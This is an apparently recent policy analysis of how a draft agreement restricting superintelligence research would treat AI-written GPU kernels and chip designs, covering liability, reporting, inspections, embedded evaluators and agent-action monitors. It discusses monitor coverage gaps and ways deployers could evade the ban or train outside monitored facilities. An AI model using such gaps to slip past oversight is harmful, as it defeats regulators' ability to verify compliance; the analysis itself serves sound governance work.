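On balance, FLOP is the measure that best fits the draft, and using it would leave most kernel work outside the clause. The exceptions are kernels that need fewer operations, such as the version of FlashAttention that skips parts of the score table and some of the AI-written kernels for Muon, the method for updating a model's weights. A kernel search can therefore produce an algorithmic gain even when nobody asked for one. The Muon kernels would probably have little effect on a whole training run, since updating the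 weights is usually a small part of the arithmetic.

### A faster matrix kernel for training

AlphaEvolve's matrix-multiplication kernel cut Gemini's training time by 1% but left the number of operations about the same, so the clause would not cover it if "resources" means FLOP. If "resources" means chip-hours, the kernel did reduce them, but not dramatically.

The clause concerns the resources needed to develop a whole system, so a kernel's own speedup matters little. The strongest candidate among the kernels described so far is the original FlashAttention, which cut the training time of GPT-2 small by 43% compared with NVIDIA's own code. This could reasonably be called a dramatic reduction if resources are measured in chip-hours, but the number of FLOP increased slightly.

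Article IV could still require companies to get permission to use a new kernel in a monitored run, even if they are free to develop it. Runs above 10^22 FLOP may use only techniques on an approved list, and inspectors would check the training code against it. The draft's definition of the methods behind frontier models includes parallelism strategies, which divide the work among chips. These mainly change how a run executes, not how many operations it needs. If they require approval, a new kernel might too.

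A few training kernels would fall under the category for distributed training. GPUs at separate sites have to exchange results over slow connections, so a kernel that compressed those results could help people train outside monitored facilities. Such a kernel wouldn't need to produce large savings to be covered.

### A kernel that only runs existing models

The draft lets companies keep running the models they have. The most relevant clause covers "methods for training", so a kernel that only speeds up answering requests should fall outside it, however large the speedup.

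The clearest example is software for Jalapeño, OpenAI's own chip, which OpenAI didn't design for training new models, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026). OpenAI reports that its latest models are helping it optimize and program the chip faster, which is effectively kernel work by AI.

The separation between training and inference is weaker on an ordinary GPU. Training includes a forward pass, and an attention kernel written to serve customers may also work there. Reinforcement learning depends even more on this kind of computation, because the model has to generate many answers to be scored. Kevin-32B, for example, generates 128 answers to each problem. A kernel that helps a model answer faster also speeds up this part of training. So even if a company "only runs existing models" with a kernel, the same kernel may also be useful for training.

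The commentary also adds some doubt, because its list of algorithmic progress includes better algorithms for inference. Scher and colleagues were less concerned about inference in 2025 because they thought existing models weren't capable enough to contribute much to developing superintelligence just by being run. They accept that a model able to automate AI development would require controls on inference too, since a faster inference kernel would then let the same chips run more automated researchers. METR's recent findings at Anthropic make that concern less distant than it was when Scher and colleagues wrote the draft.

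### A general compiler tuner

NVIDIA's CompileIQ tunes the compilation of any CUDA kernel, whether the kernel is used to train a language model or simulate the weather. Google's work on LLVM is even more general. Neither is research into training methods, although both could make training cheaper.

The exemption for application-specific work gives a compiler tuner little protection, because a tuner has no specific application and so resembles the exempt examples less than a drug-discovery model does. The tuner falls outside Article VIII mainly because it fits none of the four categories. It would lose that protection if the Research Controls division adopted the commentary's broader wording, since a better compiler might well make some AI system more efficient to train.

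It would make more sense for the ban to distinguish the tool from its use. A company that ran CompileIQ on the main kernel of a training run would then be treated the same as one that wrote a faster kernel by hand, but the people who maintain the tool would not.

The objection that kernel work serves all computing is strongest for matrix multiplication, which is as useful to engineers and climate scientists as to AI companies. Restricting work to make it faster would burden people with no interest in superintelligence. Scher and colleagues want the restriction to cause "negligible collateral damage outside of AI". They faced a similar problem with chips, where they found no clear line between AI chips and others, and used a measure of computing capacity instead of a definition.

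Governments have restricted general-purpose software before. The United States used its arms-export rules to restrict private use of cryptography until 1996, one of the precedents Scher and colleagues mention. This shows that such a rule is possible, but it also counts against adopting one, because so much ordinary software now relies on encryption. That objection is weaker for attention kernels, which have few uses outside AI, so it supports a narrow rule better than it supports no rule.

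### AI-designed chip circuits

On November 18, 2026, OpenAI reported that its models had rewritten circuits for AMD's flagship GPU and for Jalapeño. The models edited register-transfer-level code, from which software generates a chip's circuits. They used Synopsys's chip-design software to verify that each rewrite preserved the circuit's behavior and to measure the effect on power, performance and area.

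On the AMD GPU, OpenAI claims an improvement of up to 14% over a heavily optimized baseline in this combined measure, and describes it as about a year of progress in less than five months. AMD has put some of the changes into a design it sent for manufacturing. Hardwareluxx's *KI optimiert KI-Chips* points out that the 14% applies to individual blocks of circuits, so the whole GPU won't be 14% faster. OpenAI estimates that the changes on Jalapeño cut cell area by about 13% in the vector unit and 10% in the matrix unit.

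The draft is much clearer about chip design. It counts GPUs as AI chips and restricts the design of more efficient ones. It doesn't require a dramatic gain, so a 1% improvement would fall under the clause. The opening words of Article VIII might exempt a very small improvement, because they limit the whole article to research that materially advances toward superintelligence or undermines verification, but it isn't clear whether work in a listed category must also meet that test. Scher writes only that the restrictions would "potentially" include chip design.

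The same project can also include both restricted and unrestricted work. OpenAI's model produced single-digit gains for AMD's next CPU, which probably isn't an AI chip under the draft, although the definition can include hardware repurposed for AI. OpenAI also tested successive models on two small open-source processor cores for embedded devices, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest on both. That work would be unrestricted, even though it measures the skill that OpenAI applies to GPUs. OpenAI and Synopsys are now training a model to use chip-design tools. Training a model for one application seems to be exempt research, but this application would itself be restricted.

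The draft's definition of AI chips includes those that only run models, such as Jalapeño, so a smaller multiplier circuit for Jalapeño falls under Article VIII. A faster multiplication kernel for the same chip probably doesn't, because it is software rather than hardware.

Scher and colleagues have reason to be strict about chips, because AI chips become substantially more efficient every year, and a data center with efficient chips draws less power and is easier to hide. Each new chip can also raise the peak rate that limits how much kernel improvements can gain.

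However, another part of the draft already compensates for faster chips, the improvement that Article VIII expressly restricts. States must put any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s under monitoring, and the draft measures capacity by the chips' peak rates. If a new chip is twice as fast as an H100, a cluster reaches the limit with eight of them. A better kernel raises the rate that chips actually achieve but not their peak rate, so it never brings a cluster closer to the limit. The cluster rule therefore doesn't account for better kernels, which Article VIII also leaves out.

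### What "dramatically" does to small gains

The draft doesn't specify how large a reduction must be to count as dramatic. Scher and colleagues give the Transformer's 7.2x as their example of a sudden jump, but no set of kernels could match that on a run already at 40% utilization, where the maximum possible speedup is 2.5x. Kernel work could meet a lower threshold, such as halving the chip-hours, but this would take 69 successive cuts of 1%, none of them dramatic. Fifty such cuts would shorten a run by 39%, and a regulator who assessed each kernel separately would allow them all.

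The outcome would be different if the regulator judged a research program as a whole. Amazon's CompoundingKernel produced kernels for 235 problems in essentially one project. Individually, most of these kernels would do little for any training run. A similar project aimed at all the kernels in one run might save a great deal, and its staff would know that when they started. The clause covers "improvements" that would have a dramatic effect, and that word seems to allow judging either each kernel separately or the whole program.

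Small gains also complicate restrictions on the draft's main target. The chief reason for restricting research is that the FLOP needed for a given capability fall about threefold a year, or about 2% a week if spread evenly. Some steps have been much larger, but a rule that covered only those could miss much of the steady progress that Scher and colleagues call a "fast grind". This is probably why they ask for a ban on all such research in their commentary.

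The threefold figure comes from a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues, and later work casts some doubt on it. The 2025 study of the origins of algorithmic progress, described in the background section, put the ten-year gain at as little as 20x for very small runs (about 1.35x a year), compared with an earlier 22,000x (about 2.7x a year). The estimate from Meta's LLaMA 2 models was 4x a year, with a wide margin of error. The choice of rate matters a good deal for the thresholds, because a capability that takes 10^24 FLOP now would take 10^22 in 3.3 years at 4x, 4.2 years at 3x and about 15 years at 1.35x. The lowest rate comes from runs far smaller than the draft's thresholds, so it is more a reason to be cautious about extrapolating than a forecast.

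These estimates all concern the number of operations needed for a capability, so none of them measures kernel speed. Even a much higher rate would not strengthen the case for restricting kernels, which has to rest on how many chips a run needs.

### Ways to draft the rule

Scher cites several other proposals to delay superintelligence but treats the question of which research to restrict as out of scope. Anthropic's 14-day waiting period is one alternative model, but it defines the research by its purpose, and a kernel's purpose is hard to determine. Scher and colleagues describe two older models. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 restricted all data in certain fields unless a commission released it, and biologists at the 1975 Asilomar conference listed particular dangerous experiments.

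The simplest choice would be to exempt kernels. The exemption could cover any change that leaves a model's operations and outputs essentially the same, so a kernel that skipped part of the calculation would not be exempt. Kernels for training across distant sites would need a separate exception.

The draft's own figures imply a limit to the harm from such an exemption. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, using 8-bit arithmetic at 50% utilization, would need 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Perfect kernels would raise utilization to 100% and halve both times. An unmonitored cluster could then finish a forbidden run in one year instead of two. That is a real loss, but a given chip could gain this speedup only once, because utilization cannot exceed 100%.

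Listing kernels as a fifth category would give developers more certainty and treat software more like chips, but it would also raise the compiler problem again. The drafters could copy their definition of AI chips and restrict only kernels written "primarily" for training general-purpose AI. A company could still get around this limit by developing its kernels for customer service first. Unless the rule set a minimum gain, it would also cover every routine adjustment an autotuner makes.

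Counting gains cumulatively would deal with small improvements directly. If each change i removes a share c_i of a run's remaining time, the total speedup since the agreement began is

$$G = \prod_i \frac{1}{1-c_i}$$

An agreement could make further kernel work controlled research once G reached 1.5. With cuts of 1% each, G would pass that limit at the forty-first cut. To keep developers from choosing a convenient baseline, inspectors would have to time a fixed training run on a fixed chip, and they would need a new reference whenever models or chips changed. They would also have to decide how to count kernels that anyone can download. If each company had its own total, several could share their gains and all stay under the limit.

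The remaining choice is to allow the research and tighten the limits on computing as efficiency rises. The draft already lets the technical body lower its FLOP thresholds, and MIRI explains that the body would test new models to decide when to do so. Lowering the thresholds suits algorithmic gains. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the ban would have to start at about 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP after one year to forbid the same capabilities.

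For kernels it would be the wrong adjustment. If kernels became 1.25 times as fast and the technical body lowered the ban from 10^24 to 8 × 10^23 FLOP, it would forbid models no more capable than those it had allowed before. The limit that faster kernels weaken is the one on unmonitored chips. To keep the time to a forbidden run at two years, that limit would have to be

$$N = 16 \times \frac{50\%}{u}$$

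The limit would be 8/u H100s, where u is the utilization that the best available kernels achieve. At 62.5% utilization, the limit would be 12.8, or 12 whole chips, and at 100% it would be 8.

Scher and colleagues mention 8 H100s as a possible lower limit, for other reasons. Adopting that limit from the start would cancel the largest gain that kernels could bring at that precision, without anyone having to decide what counts as kernel research. It would burden the people who look for chips and those who own small clusters. Scher and colleagues expect that clusters below 100 chips may already be quite hard to find, and a well-funded university lab has about 16 H100s.

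## Who is responsible when a tool finds the gain

Tighter chip limits would spare regulators from deciding what counts as kernel research. An agreement that restricts the research anyway needs someone to hold responsible for that research. Rules for human researchers assume that someone chooses the topic, so a ban can stop the work before it starts. They also assume that this person knows what they have found and can report it, and that a government can order them to stop.

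Most kernel work would fall outside the draft agreement, so testing these assumptions requires a method it covers. Suppose the Research Controls division has banned a kernel method that compresses the results GPUs send one another so well that someone could train a large model on small clusters in different cities.

### Four ways to find a banned method

| Arrangement | Who chooses the topic | Who knows the result | Who can stop it |
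|---|---|---|---|
| An engineer asks for one faster kernel | The engineer | The engineer, if they understand the code | The engineer |
| A manager tells an agent to cut training cost by any means | The agent, within the manager's goal | Whoever reads the agent's records | The manager |
| A tuner runs unattended in every software build | Nobody, once someone has set it up | Usually nobody | Whoever maintains the build |
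| An agent meets the banned method while doing another job | Nobody | Perhaps nobody | Nobody, until after the discovery |

The engineer with a single request is most like a human researcher, because they have chosen an operation and can ask the authorities whether work on it is allowed. But they may not know what they have found. The median kernel from Amazon's CompoundingKernel was about 7,000 lines long, and agents sometimes change the algorithm as well as the code. An engineer who asks for a faster exchange of data between GPUs could get the banned compression method without recognizing it.

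The manager's goal of cutting training cost "by any means" allows better tiling and cheaper chips as well as the banned method, so a list of forbidden topics doesn't settle whether the search may start. Still, the manager could foresee the problem and exclude restricted methods in the instructions. Stopping the search is also practical, since Amazon's staff stopped all their agents more than a dozen times to repair the tools.

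Running a tuner unattended in every build is partly hypothetical. NVIDIA doesn't describe this setup for CompileIQ, though it reports that leading AI labs already use the tool in production. CompileIQ returns the best configuration and its score, neither of which explains why the kernel became faster. However, this arrangement is the least likely to produce a banned method, because CompileIQ selects from versions that the compiler can already generate, so it could speed up an existing compression kernel but couldn't create a new one.

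An accidental discovery is harder to prevent. Suppose an agent is speeding up a weather simulation that runs at several computing centers. Slow connections between the centers limit the simulation too, so the agent could invent the same compression method, or find it on the web and copy it. By the time anyone notices, the method may be in an archive that other agents use for their starting points.

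### Whom the draft agreement reaches

The draft has no separate rule for research by machines. It requires member states to prohibit and prevent banned research "by any entity" within their jurisdiction. Article IX also requires each state to penalize researchers and organizations that do restricted research, and to change its laws if necessary.

These duties probably apply to the deployer, the person or organization that runs the AI system and controls its use. Article VIII describes restricted research by what it would achieve, not by who does it. Scher and colleagues also mention that an existing AI system might do research just by running, so they evidently didn't think research needs a human researcher. Article I forbids states to "engage in or permit" activities that materially advance toward superintelligence, and the commentary explains that the agreement must prevent accidents too.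 A company could not easily excuse itself by saying that its agent had done the work.

The draft doesn't define "research", so someone could argue that a tuner only adjusts settings rather than does research. But legal definitions can be broad. For atomic energy law, the U.S. Code's *Definitions* include "theoretical analysis, exploration, or experimentation" in research and development. A loop that tries kernels and times them is experimentation in the ordinary sense.

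The draft doesn't define "entity" either, so someone might argue that the AI system itself is the entity. That reading wouldn't help much, because a state can't deter software with a fine. The atomic energy definition of a "person" lists individuals, companies, governments and similar bodies, and ends with "or other entity". A court would probably read that phrase as covering other bodies of the same kind.

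#### Model providers and chip owners

The argument for holding other companies responsible is based on Article VIII, paragraph 4, which forbids assisting banned research, including by "funding, procuring, hosting, supervising, teaching, publishing, providing controlled tools or chips". Several of these terms fit an automated search well, because the deployer funds and supervises it, the model provider hosts the language model, and a cloud company provides the chips.

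Scher and colleagues say they listed so many activities because research can be split between countries. In their example, a company in one country hires an employee in a second, who operates chips in a third. The example also holds if an AI agent on a model provider's servers replaces the employee.

The main argument against this reading is that paragraph 4 binds states. Taken literally, it would stop a government from lending its own supercomputer to a banned project, but a private cloud company would break no rule until its government passed a law. The commentary favors the reading, since it holds each state responsible for preventing the individual activities, which would include hosting by private companies.

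The draft leaves two terms unclear. It doesn't specify whether someone must know what they are helping with to "assist" it. That is what the word normally implies, but a model provider with millions of users doesn't know what most of them are doing. The draft also doesn't define "controlled tools". A definition limited to software made for banned research would leave out Claude, the general-purpose model behind both AVO and CompoundingKernel, while one that included any tool that could find a banned method would cover every capable coding agent.

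The draft also requires anyone with a cluster larger than 16 H100s to keep it in a declared facility, and the operator may have to declare what it runs. But these checks are mainly meant to detect large training runs, and a kernel search can be small. Sakana's later system needed four H100s for about an hour and a half. A deployer with four GPUs of its own could run such a search without using a cloud company or declaring anything.

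The draft covers the deployer fairly clearly. It covers the model provider and the chip owner only if they know about the research or if national laws impose a wider duty. States have the strictest obligation because their duty to "prevent" banned research has no exception for accidents, so a state could break the agreement even if nobody involved in the search did anything wrong.

The draft lets each state decide how much of that risk to pass on to companies. Penalties must be proportionate to the violation and strong enough to deter. Read literally, the draft would apply them to all restricted research, even though Article VIII allows controlled research under monitoring. Presumably a state would punish only those who did controlled research without telling anyone. The harshest idea, treating the development of superintelligence as a crime against humanity, covers only researchers who seek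 it deliberately.

### Reporting an accidental discovery

Article IX requires each state to set up a secure way to report and contain "inadvertent discoveries" of restricted research. Scher and colleagues suggest borrowing from the US Department of Energy's system for reporting incidents and from official instructions for cleaning up leaks of classified information.

This channel suits the agent that was working on a weather simulation, but it is less clear whether it suits the agent told to cut costs by any means. That agent's manager gave an instruction that made a banned method fairly likely, without asking for one. If the manager can call the discovery inadvertent, managers can use vague instructions to get around the ban, but if not, the manager has a reason to hide the discovery.

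The draft doesn't resolve this. It requires states to build the reporting channel, but it doesn't explicitly require finders to use it, and it doesn't protect them if they do. Article X protects whistleblowers who report violations in good faith. That would help an employee who reported an employer, but it doesn't clearly protect a company that reports itself. A state could add this protection by waiving penalties for anyone who promptly reports a discovery and stops using it.

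A tool's discovery is also harder to contain than a person's. An employee can sign a nondisclosure agreement, but a kernel search leaves copies in its archive, its logs and the prompts of later agents. If the developer has also trained the model on successful kernels with reinforcement learning, the model may be able to produce the method again even after the kernel is deleted.

Reports also have to go to the Research Controls division, which includes a representative from every member state. The division needs to know what to ban, but a detailed report could show other governments how to use the method. Under the draft, states and the technical body should protect confidential information. It would be safer to report the discovery's effect and keep the code at the site unless the division needed it.

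### What existing laws attach to

Scher and colleagues cite several American laws as precedents for restricting research. These laws cover different things (sharing, information and patent applications), so they would apply very differently to a kernel written by an AI system.

#### Deemed exports

*Export*, an export control regulation from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, counts releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as an export, which lawyers call a deemed export. The Code of Federal Regulations (2016) treats it as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Boston College's *Key Definitions* defines a foreign person as an individual or entity that is not a US person.

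An AI system has no citizenship, so writing a kernel isn't in itself a release to a foreign person. A release can happen when a foreign colleague opens the file, because the Code of Federal Regulations' *Release* (2016) counts visual inspection that reveals technology or source code as a release. It also requires authorization for "any act" that causes a release, which seems broad enough to cover an agent that copies controlled code into a shared folder. It doesn't specify whether the agent's user is at fault in that case.

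The rule for deemed exports excludes object code, the compiled form of a program. If a kernel's source code were controlled, a foreign engineer in California might need a license to read it but not to receive the compiled version. Sending the compiled version abroad could still count as an ordinary export.

The more basic problem with using this law as a model for a research ban is that it controls who learns about a technology but doesn't stop anyone from developing it. A team of American citizens could find a banned kernel and use it in training without releasing anything to a foreign person.

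#### Born secret

The US Atomic Energy Act defines Restricted Data as "all data concerning" the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. People call such information "born secret" because it is restricted without an official having to classify it. The definition doesn't mention who produced the data, so a weapon design from an AI system would fit it as easily as one from a physicist.

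The regulations are more cautious. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), the government presumes that new information within the definition is classified until an official has reviewed it. But if someone in the United States generated the information privately, without a government contract, the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy must decide in writing whether it is classified and can't delegate that decision.

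One senior official can make such a decision for an occasional weapon design, but not for thousands of kernels a day. The regulations also let an official restrict new information in a subject that the government has already declassified, but not if that information has spread widely in the open literature. Much kernel code is already public, so a similar exception for AI research would exempt a good deal of it.

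It is also unclear, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge, whether the government can constitutionally classify information that private citizens produce. In *United States v. The Progressive* (1979), the government tried to stop a magazine from revealing how a hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule on the free speech question.

#### Secrecy orders and inventorship

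The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 applies to patent applications. Scher and colleagues report that US agencies can use it to stop inventors from disclosing, publishing or even using an invention, and that agencies have issued hundreds of secrecy orders on cryptography. A company that keeps its kernels as trade secrets does not file patent applications for them, so the Act would not cover them.

Automated discovery may widen this gap, because a patent needs a human inventor. The US Patent and Trademark Office's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) instructs examiners to reject claims in any application that names an AI system as an inventor. A person who uses AI can still be the inventor, but only if they conceived the invention, which means having a specific solution in mind and not just "a general goal or research plan."

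An engineer who asks for a faster kernel and a manager who wants cheaper training both have general goals. If the AI system supplied the whole solution, neither seems to meet this standard. The person who guided KernelSeek with questions was more closely involved, but the questions contained no solutions either.

In practice, a company may still get a patent. The USPTO generally presumes that the people named in an application are the real inventors. Rich and Borella (2025) also observe that the agency is encouraging examiners to be more flexible and more favorable to granting patents. They attribute the new guidance to a change of administration, not a change in the law. *USPTO Issues New Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions (November 2025)* (Garg and Chagoya Cortés, 2026) calls the guidance a significant policy shift. Under either reading, inventors must still be natural persons,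 as a federal appeals court ruled in 2022.

Inventorship would be a poor test of responsibility for banned research because it would leave nobody responsible for the discoveries in which the AI system did the most. But USPTO guidance treats AI systems as instruments, like laboratory equipment, so a system doesn't become the inventor when there is no human one. A research ban could also treat the system as an instrument and hold its user responsible for how they used it, whether or not they had conceived the result.

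### Three rules for responsibility

#### Strict liability for the deployer

Under strict liability, the deployer would be responsible for a banned discovery no matter what it knew. The argument for this rule is that the deployer sets the goal, chooses the tools and decides how long the search runs. It could not escape a penalty by leaving the code unread. Inspectors would also not have to prove what someone understood about a 7,000-line kernel, which is difficult.

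Ordinary software companies would have to check a lot of output. If a company runs a tuner in 100 builds a day and each search tries 500 versions, it has 50,000 versions to screen daily. If the screening program wrongly flags one in 1,000, engineers have to investigate 50 false alarms a day. At half an hour each, that is 25 hours of work, enough to occupy about three people at a company that may have nothing to do with AI. Many companies would turn the tuner off instead and accept slower software. Volunteers who maintain free software couldn't do the checks at all.

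The amount of checking depends on what counts as a discovery. If the rule counts only the version the company keeps from each search, the same company has 100 versions to check and gets one false alarm every ten days. The rule would then miss a banned method that the tuner discarded, but a discarded version that nobody has looked at is unlikely to help anyone train a model.

Strict liability also discourages companies from reporting accidents, since a company that did so would be confessing to an offense. A strict liability rule would need an exception for prompt reports.

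#### Liability only with knowledge

A rule that punishes only deployers who know they have a banned method would place little burden on ordinary engineers. A team tuning a database would not have to inspect every version, and would have to act only if someone recognized a banned method.

A rule that depends on what a company knew rewards ignorance. A company could let its agents put kernels straight into production, keep few records and truthfully claim that nobody knew what the kernels did. The incentive would be strongest where automated search is most useful, because people can't read all the code there.

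Adding negligence would remove much of this incentive. The Department of Energy's classification rules already do this. They allow sanctions for a "knowing, willful, or negligent" breach that leads to the misclassification of information. A standard way to think about negligence, from the American judge Learned Hand, is that someone is careless if they omit a precaution for which

$$B < pL$$

where B is the cost of the precaution, p is the probability of the harm it would prevent and L is the size of that harm. Adding "do not use restricted methods" to an agent's instructions costs almost nothing, so a manager who asks for cheaper training by any means should do it. Checking every build of a weather program costs a lot and would very rarely find anything, so leaving it out would usually be reasonable.

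An instruction alone may not be enough for a large search aimed at training, because agents don't always follow instructions and a company that runs a thousand of them can afford some automatic screening. Courts would have to decide how much care is reasonable in such cases, and until they did, companies wouldn't know for certain what was required of them.

#### A license for the search tool

Under a licensing system, a company would need permission before running an automated kernel search, perhaps on condition that it kept records and excluded certain targets. The authorities would have to prove only that the company had run the search without a license, not what anyone knew about a particular kernel. The draft's term "controlled tools" could provide a legal basis for licensing.

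The tool is hard to define. The basic search loop fits in about ten lines of code, genetic algorithms are decades old, and anyone can install CompileIQ with a single command. The most capable searches add a general-purpose language model that also writes websites and fixes bugs. A license requirement would be easy to evade if it covered the loop, and would extend to most professional programming if it covered the model. Compiler developers would need permission for routine tests, and a small company might wait weeks to tune a program that a licensed competitor could tune overnight.

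A size limit would spare small users, but a small search can still succeed. KernelSeek beat FlashAttention-3 on one machine. Licensing would work better for a few companies that run very large searches on training code. Those companies will often also train large models, so they will already need approval under the draft.

#### Separating discovery from use

The best general rule seems to be that people are liable only if they acted knowingly or negligently. This covers a manager who gives a careless instruction, without making every software company inspect its builds. Someone who finds a gain and promptly reports it should not be punished. A model provider or chip owner should be responsible if it knowingly helps or ignores clear warnings, but not merely because a customer used its service.

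Strict liability makes more sense when a company uses a banned method in a training run above 10^22 FLOP. Inspectors would already be reviewing the code for such a run, so the company has a reason and an opportunity to check the kernels. The burden also would not fall on people who make databases or weather programs.

This division would leave a gap for the compression kernel, because its purpose is to make training possible outside monitored facilities. Someone could use it on several small clusters without submitting any code. For methods like this, the law would also have to restrict publication, as paragraph 4 does. A programmer who released the kernel as part of a weather program, without knowing what else it could do, would not be liable under the knowledge rule. The authorities could order the programmer to take it down but could not recover copies already downloaded.

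## How compliance could be checked

Any rule about who is responsible for banned research depends on someone finding out that the research happened. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would check research mainly by tracking people, and training mainly by tracking chips. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence*, a talk from about three months before the draft came out, Scher (2025) called the checks on research "one of our big question marks" and described the list of methods as a kitchen-sink approach.

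### Keeping track of researchers

Under Article IX, American and Chinese officials would interview people who have done restricted research or who work in related fields. A researcher's own government could sit in to prevent misconduct. The officials would also track where these people work and place auditors in high-risk organizations, such as former AI companies. Scher gives the example of a company that promises to stop frontier training and work only on products. Auditors inside the company could check this, much as two resident inspectors watch each nuclear power plant in the United States.

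Article X adds protection for whistleblowers. States would have to prevent retaliation against employees, contractors and suppliers who report violations, and against their families. They would also offer asylum and void any nondisclosure agreement that blocks such a report. A credible tip could lead to a challenge inspection, and the state would then have to open the suspected site within 24 hours. The United States and China would both have to approve the inspection, and no country would face more than 20 a year unless the two governments agreed to change the limit.

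These methods only work for a fairly small group of people. Scher and colleagues added up the contributors listed for six well-known models and got 2,708, then raised this to about 5,000 to account for companies that publish no such lists. They think only a few hundred of these people are critical to frontier AI. By comparison, about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, the main hardware companies employ around a million, and an estimated 47 million people are professional software developers.

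The draft's figure of thousands or tens of thousands therefore covers people who could help build a frontier model. Many more could run a kernel search. The team at Intellifusion thought that limited knowledge of GPU programming was enough to steer its agents. If so, a good share of ordinary software developers could do it. Scher also said the small headcount helps only "as long as it's mainly humans that you're worried about and not AIs".

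### Thirty thousand agents

In August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*. That is six times the draft's estimate of the number of researchers at all the top AI companies combined. The comparison exaggerates the change, since one employee can run many agents and some of the agents' work is routine. But the agents don't have employment records and can't seek asylum in another country.

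Inspectors can still usually interview someone involved in the work. Anthropic rates Claude as leading 26% of its AI research and development, meaning Claude does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. The company rates none of the work as fully autonomous. A supervisor can tell an inspector what the goal was, but may know little about how the agent reached it.

Agents leave more complete records than people. Anthropic says that a monitor screens every action on the platform before the agent carries it out. In August the monitor examined more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000. A separate system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that Anthropic plans to publish figures like these regularly, but they are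 the company's own.

An inspectorate could run a second monitor on the same records to look for restricted research. Even if it flagged only one decision in 47,000, people reviewing 50 cases a week would cover only about 1% of the flagged cases. The actual flag rate could be much higher, because blocked actions are rare by design, while engineers routinely optimize code.

The headcount is still useful against a secret project to build superintelligence, because such a project would still need some of the few hundred people whom governments could watch. According to Sam McCandlish of Anthropic, in the statement in ETV Bharat, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training alone. The headcount is of little use against a kernel search, which can run without human guidance, as NVIDIA's AVO agent did for seven days.

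### Auditors inside AI companies

AI companies have begun to let in the outside evaluators they promised in September 2026, who are a partial counterpart to the draft's embedded auditors. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* describes the arrangement Anthropic announced on October 15. Under it, six METR employees have a desk, company equipment and about the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, privileged exchanges with lawyers or, by default, the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance.

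OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluation groups on November 16, according to thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Depending on the evaluation, the groups can get access to source code, training data, unfinished versions of models and monitoring systems. Thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that their access falls short of the employee-level access OpenAI had promised. One of the four, Apollo Research, will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months. It can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. An inspectorate that relied on interviews could hardly accept that condition, because the company could hold back evidence against itself.

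Trade secrets are the main obstacle. Both companies worried that evaluators would carry information to competitors, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working with two companies at once. The problem would be much worse under the agreement, because the auditors would come from the American and Chinese governments.

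Redaction is a bigger problem for a research ban than for most safety rules, because an auditor looking for banned research would need the kind of evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's study of the company's pace. METR did publish a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can judge how much of the argument is missing. Inspectors could use the same format for reports to other governments.

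Another difficulty is keeping evaluators independent. Anthropic named Accenture's AI business, Faculty, as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Under the draft, governments would supply the auditors, which would replace commercial conflicts of interest with national ones.

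The draft would protect whistleblowers who report a violation in good faith, but someone would still have to decide whether a particular conversation was such a report. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI fired three employees in October 2026, and that two of them believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says they broke its rules on sensitive information.

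These arrangements show that AI companies can let outside evaluators work inside them for months. The evaluators are looking at alignment, safeguards and incidents, so the arrangements haven't tested whether an outsider can find a specific piece of restricted research.

### Chips and approved methods

The checks on computing start with the limit of 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. Two servers with eight H100s each would be allowed, but a third in the same building would put the owner over the limit. States would have 120 days to move larger clusters into declared facilities or declare the facilities that already house them. They would also update the register of chips at least every 90 days. Scher and colleagues expect clusters of 100,000 chips to be easy to find and clusters of 10,000 probably easy too, but they are unsure about clusters of 1,000.

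Article VII allows inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power, heat and network traffic at the declared sites. Operators might have to declare what their chips are doing, and inspectors could repeat some of the work to check. Chips that inspectors can't verify would have to be switched off. Article VII's example of a prohibited activity is large-scale training, but according to MIRI's summary, sites must also be able to show that their chips aren't doing prohibited research.

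Large training runs need fast connections, so one method is to link groups of chips only with slow cables. This would make training across many groups very inefficient but hardly affect inference. Suppose two groups are training a model with 10 billion parameters and have to exchange a two-byte correction for each parameter at every step. That is 20 gigabytes, which takes 6.4 seconds to send at 25 gigabits per second, the rate above which the draft treats separate machines as one cluster. During inference, by contrast, a model sends only a few kilobytes of text to answer a question.

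Slow cables would not stop a kernel search either. Most searches time each candidate on a single GPU and send back a few numbers, so their network traffic would look like inference traffic. Article VII also lets the technical body cap a chip's arithmetic rate or memory bandwidth. Such a cap would interfere with a search more, because the fastest kernel on a slowed-down chip may not be the fastest on a normal one.

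Before any training run above 10^22 FLOP, inspectors would get all the training code and data and check that the run uses only approved techniques. They would also approve in advance a set of small changes the developer could make during the run. Scher and colleagues would treat an unapproved method in the code as evidence that someone had done restricted research, so inspecting training runs would also be a way to check for such research.

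### Inference is harder to check than training

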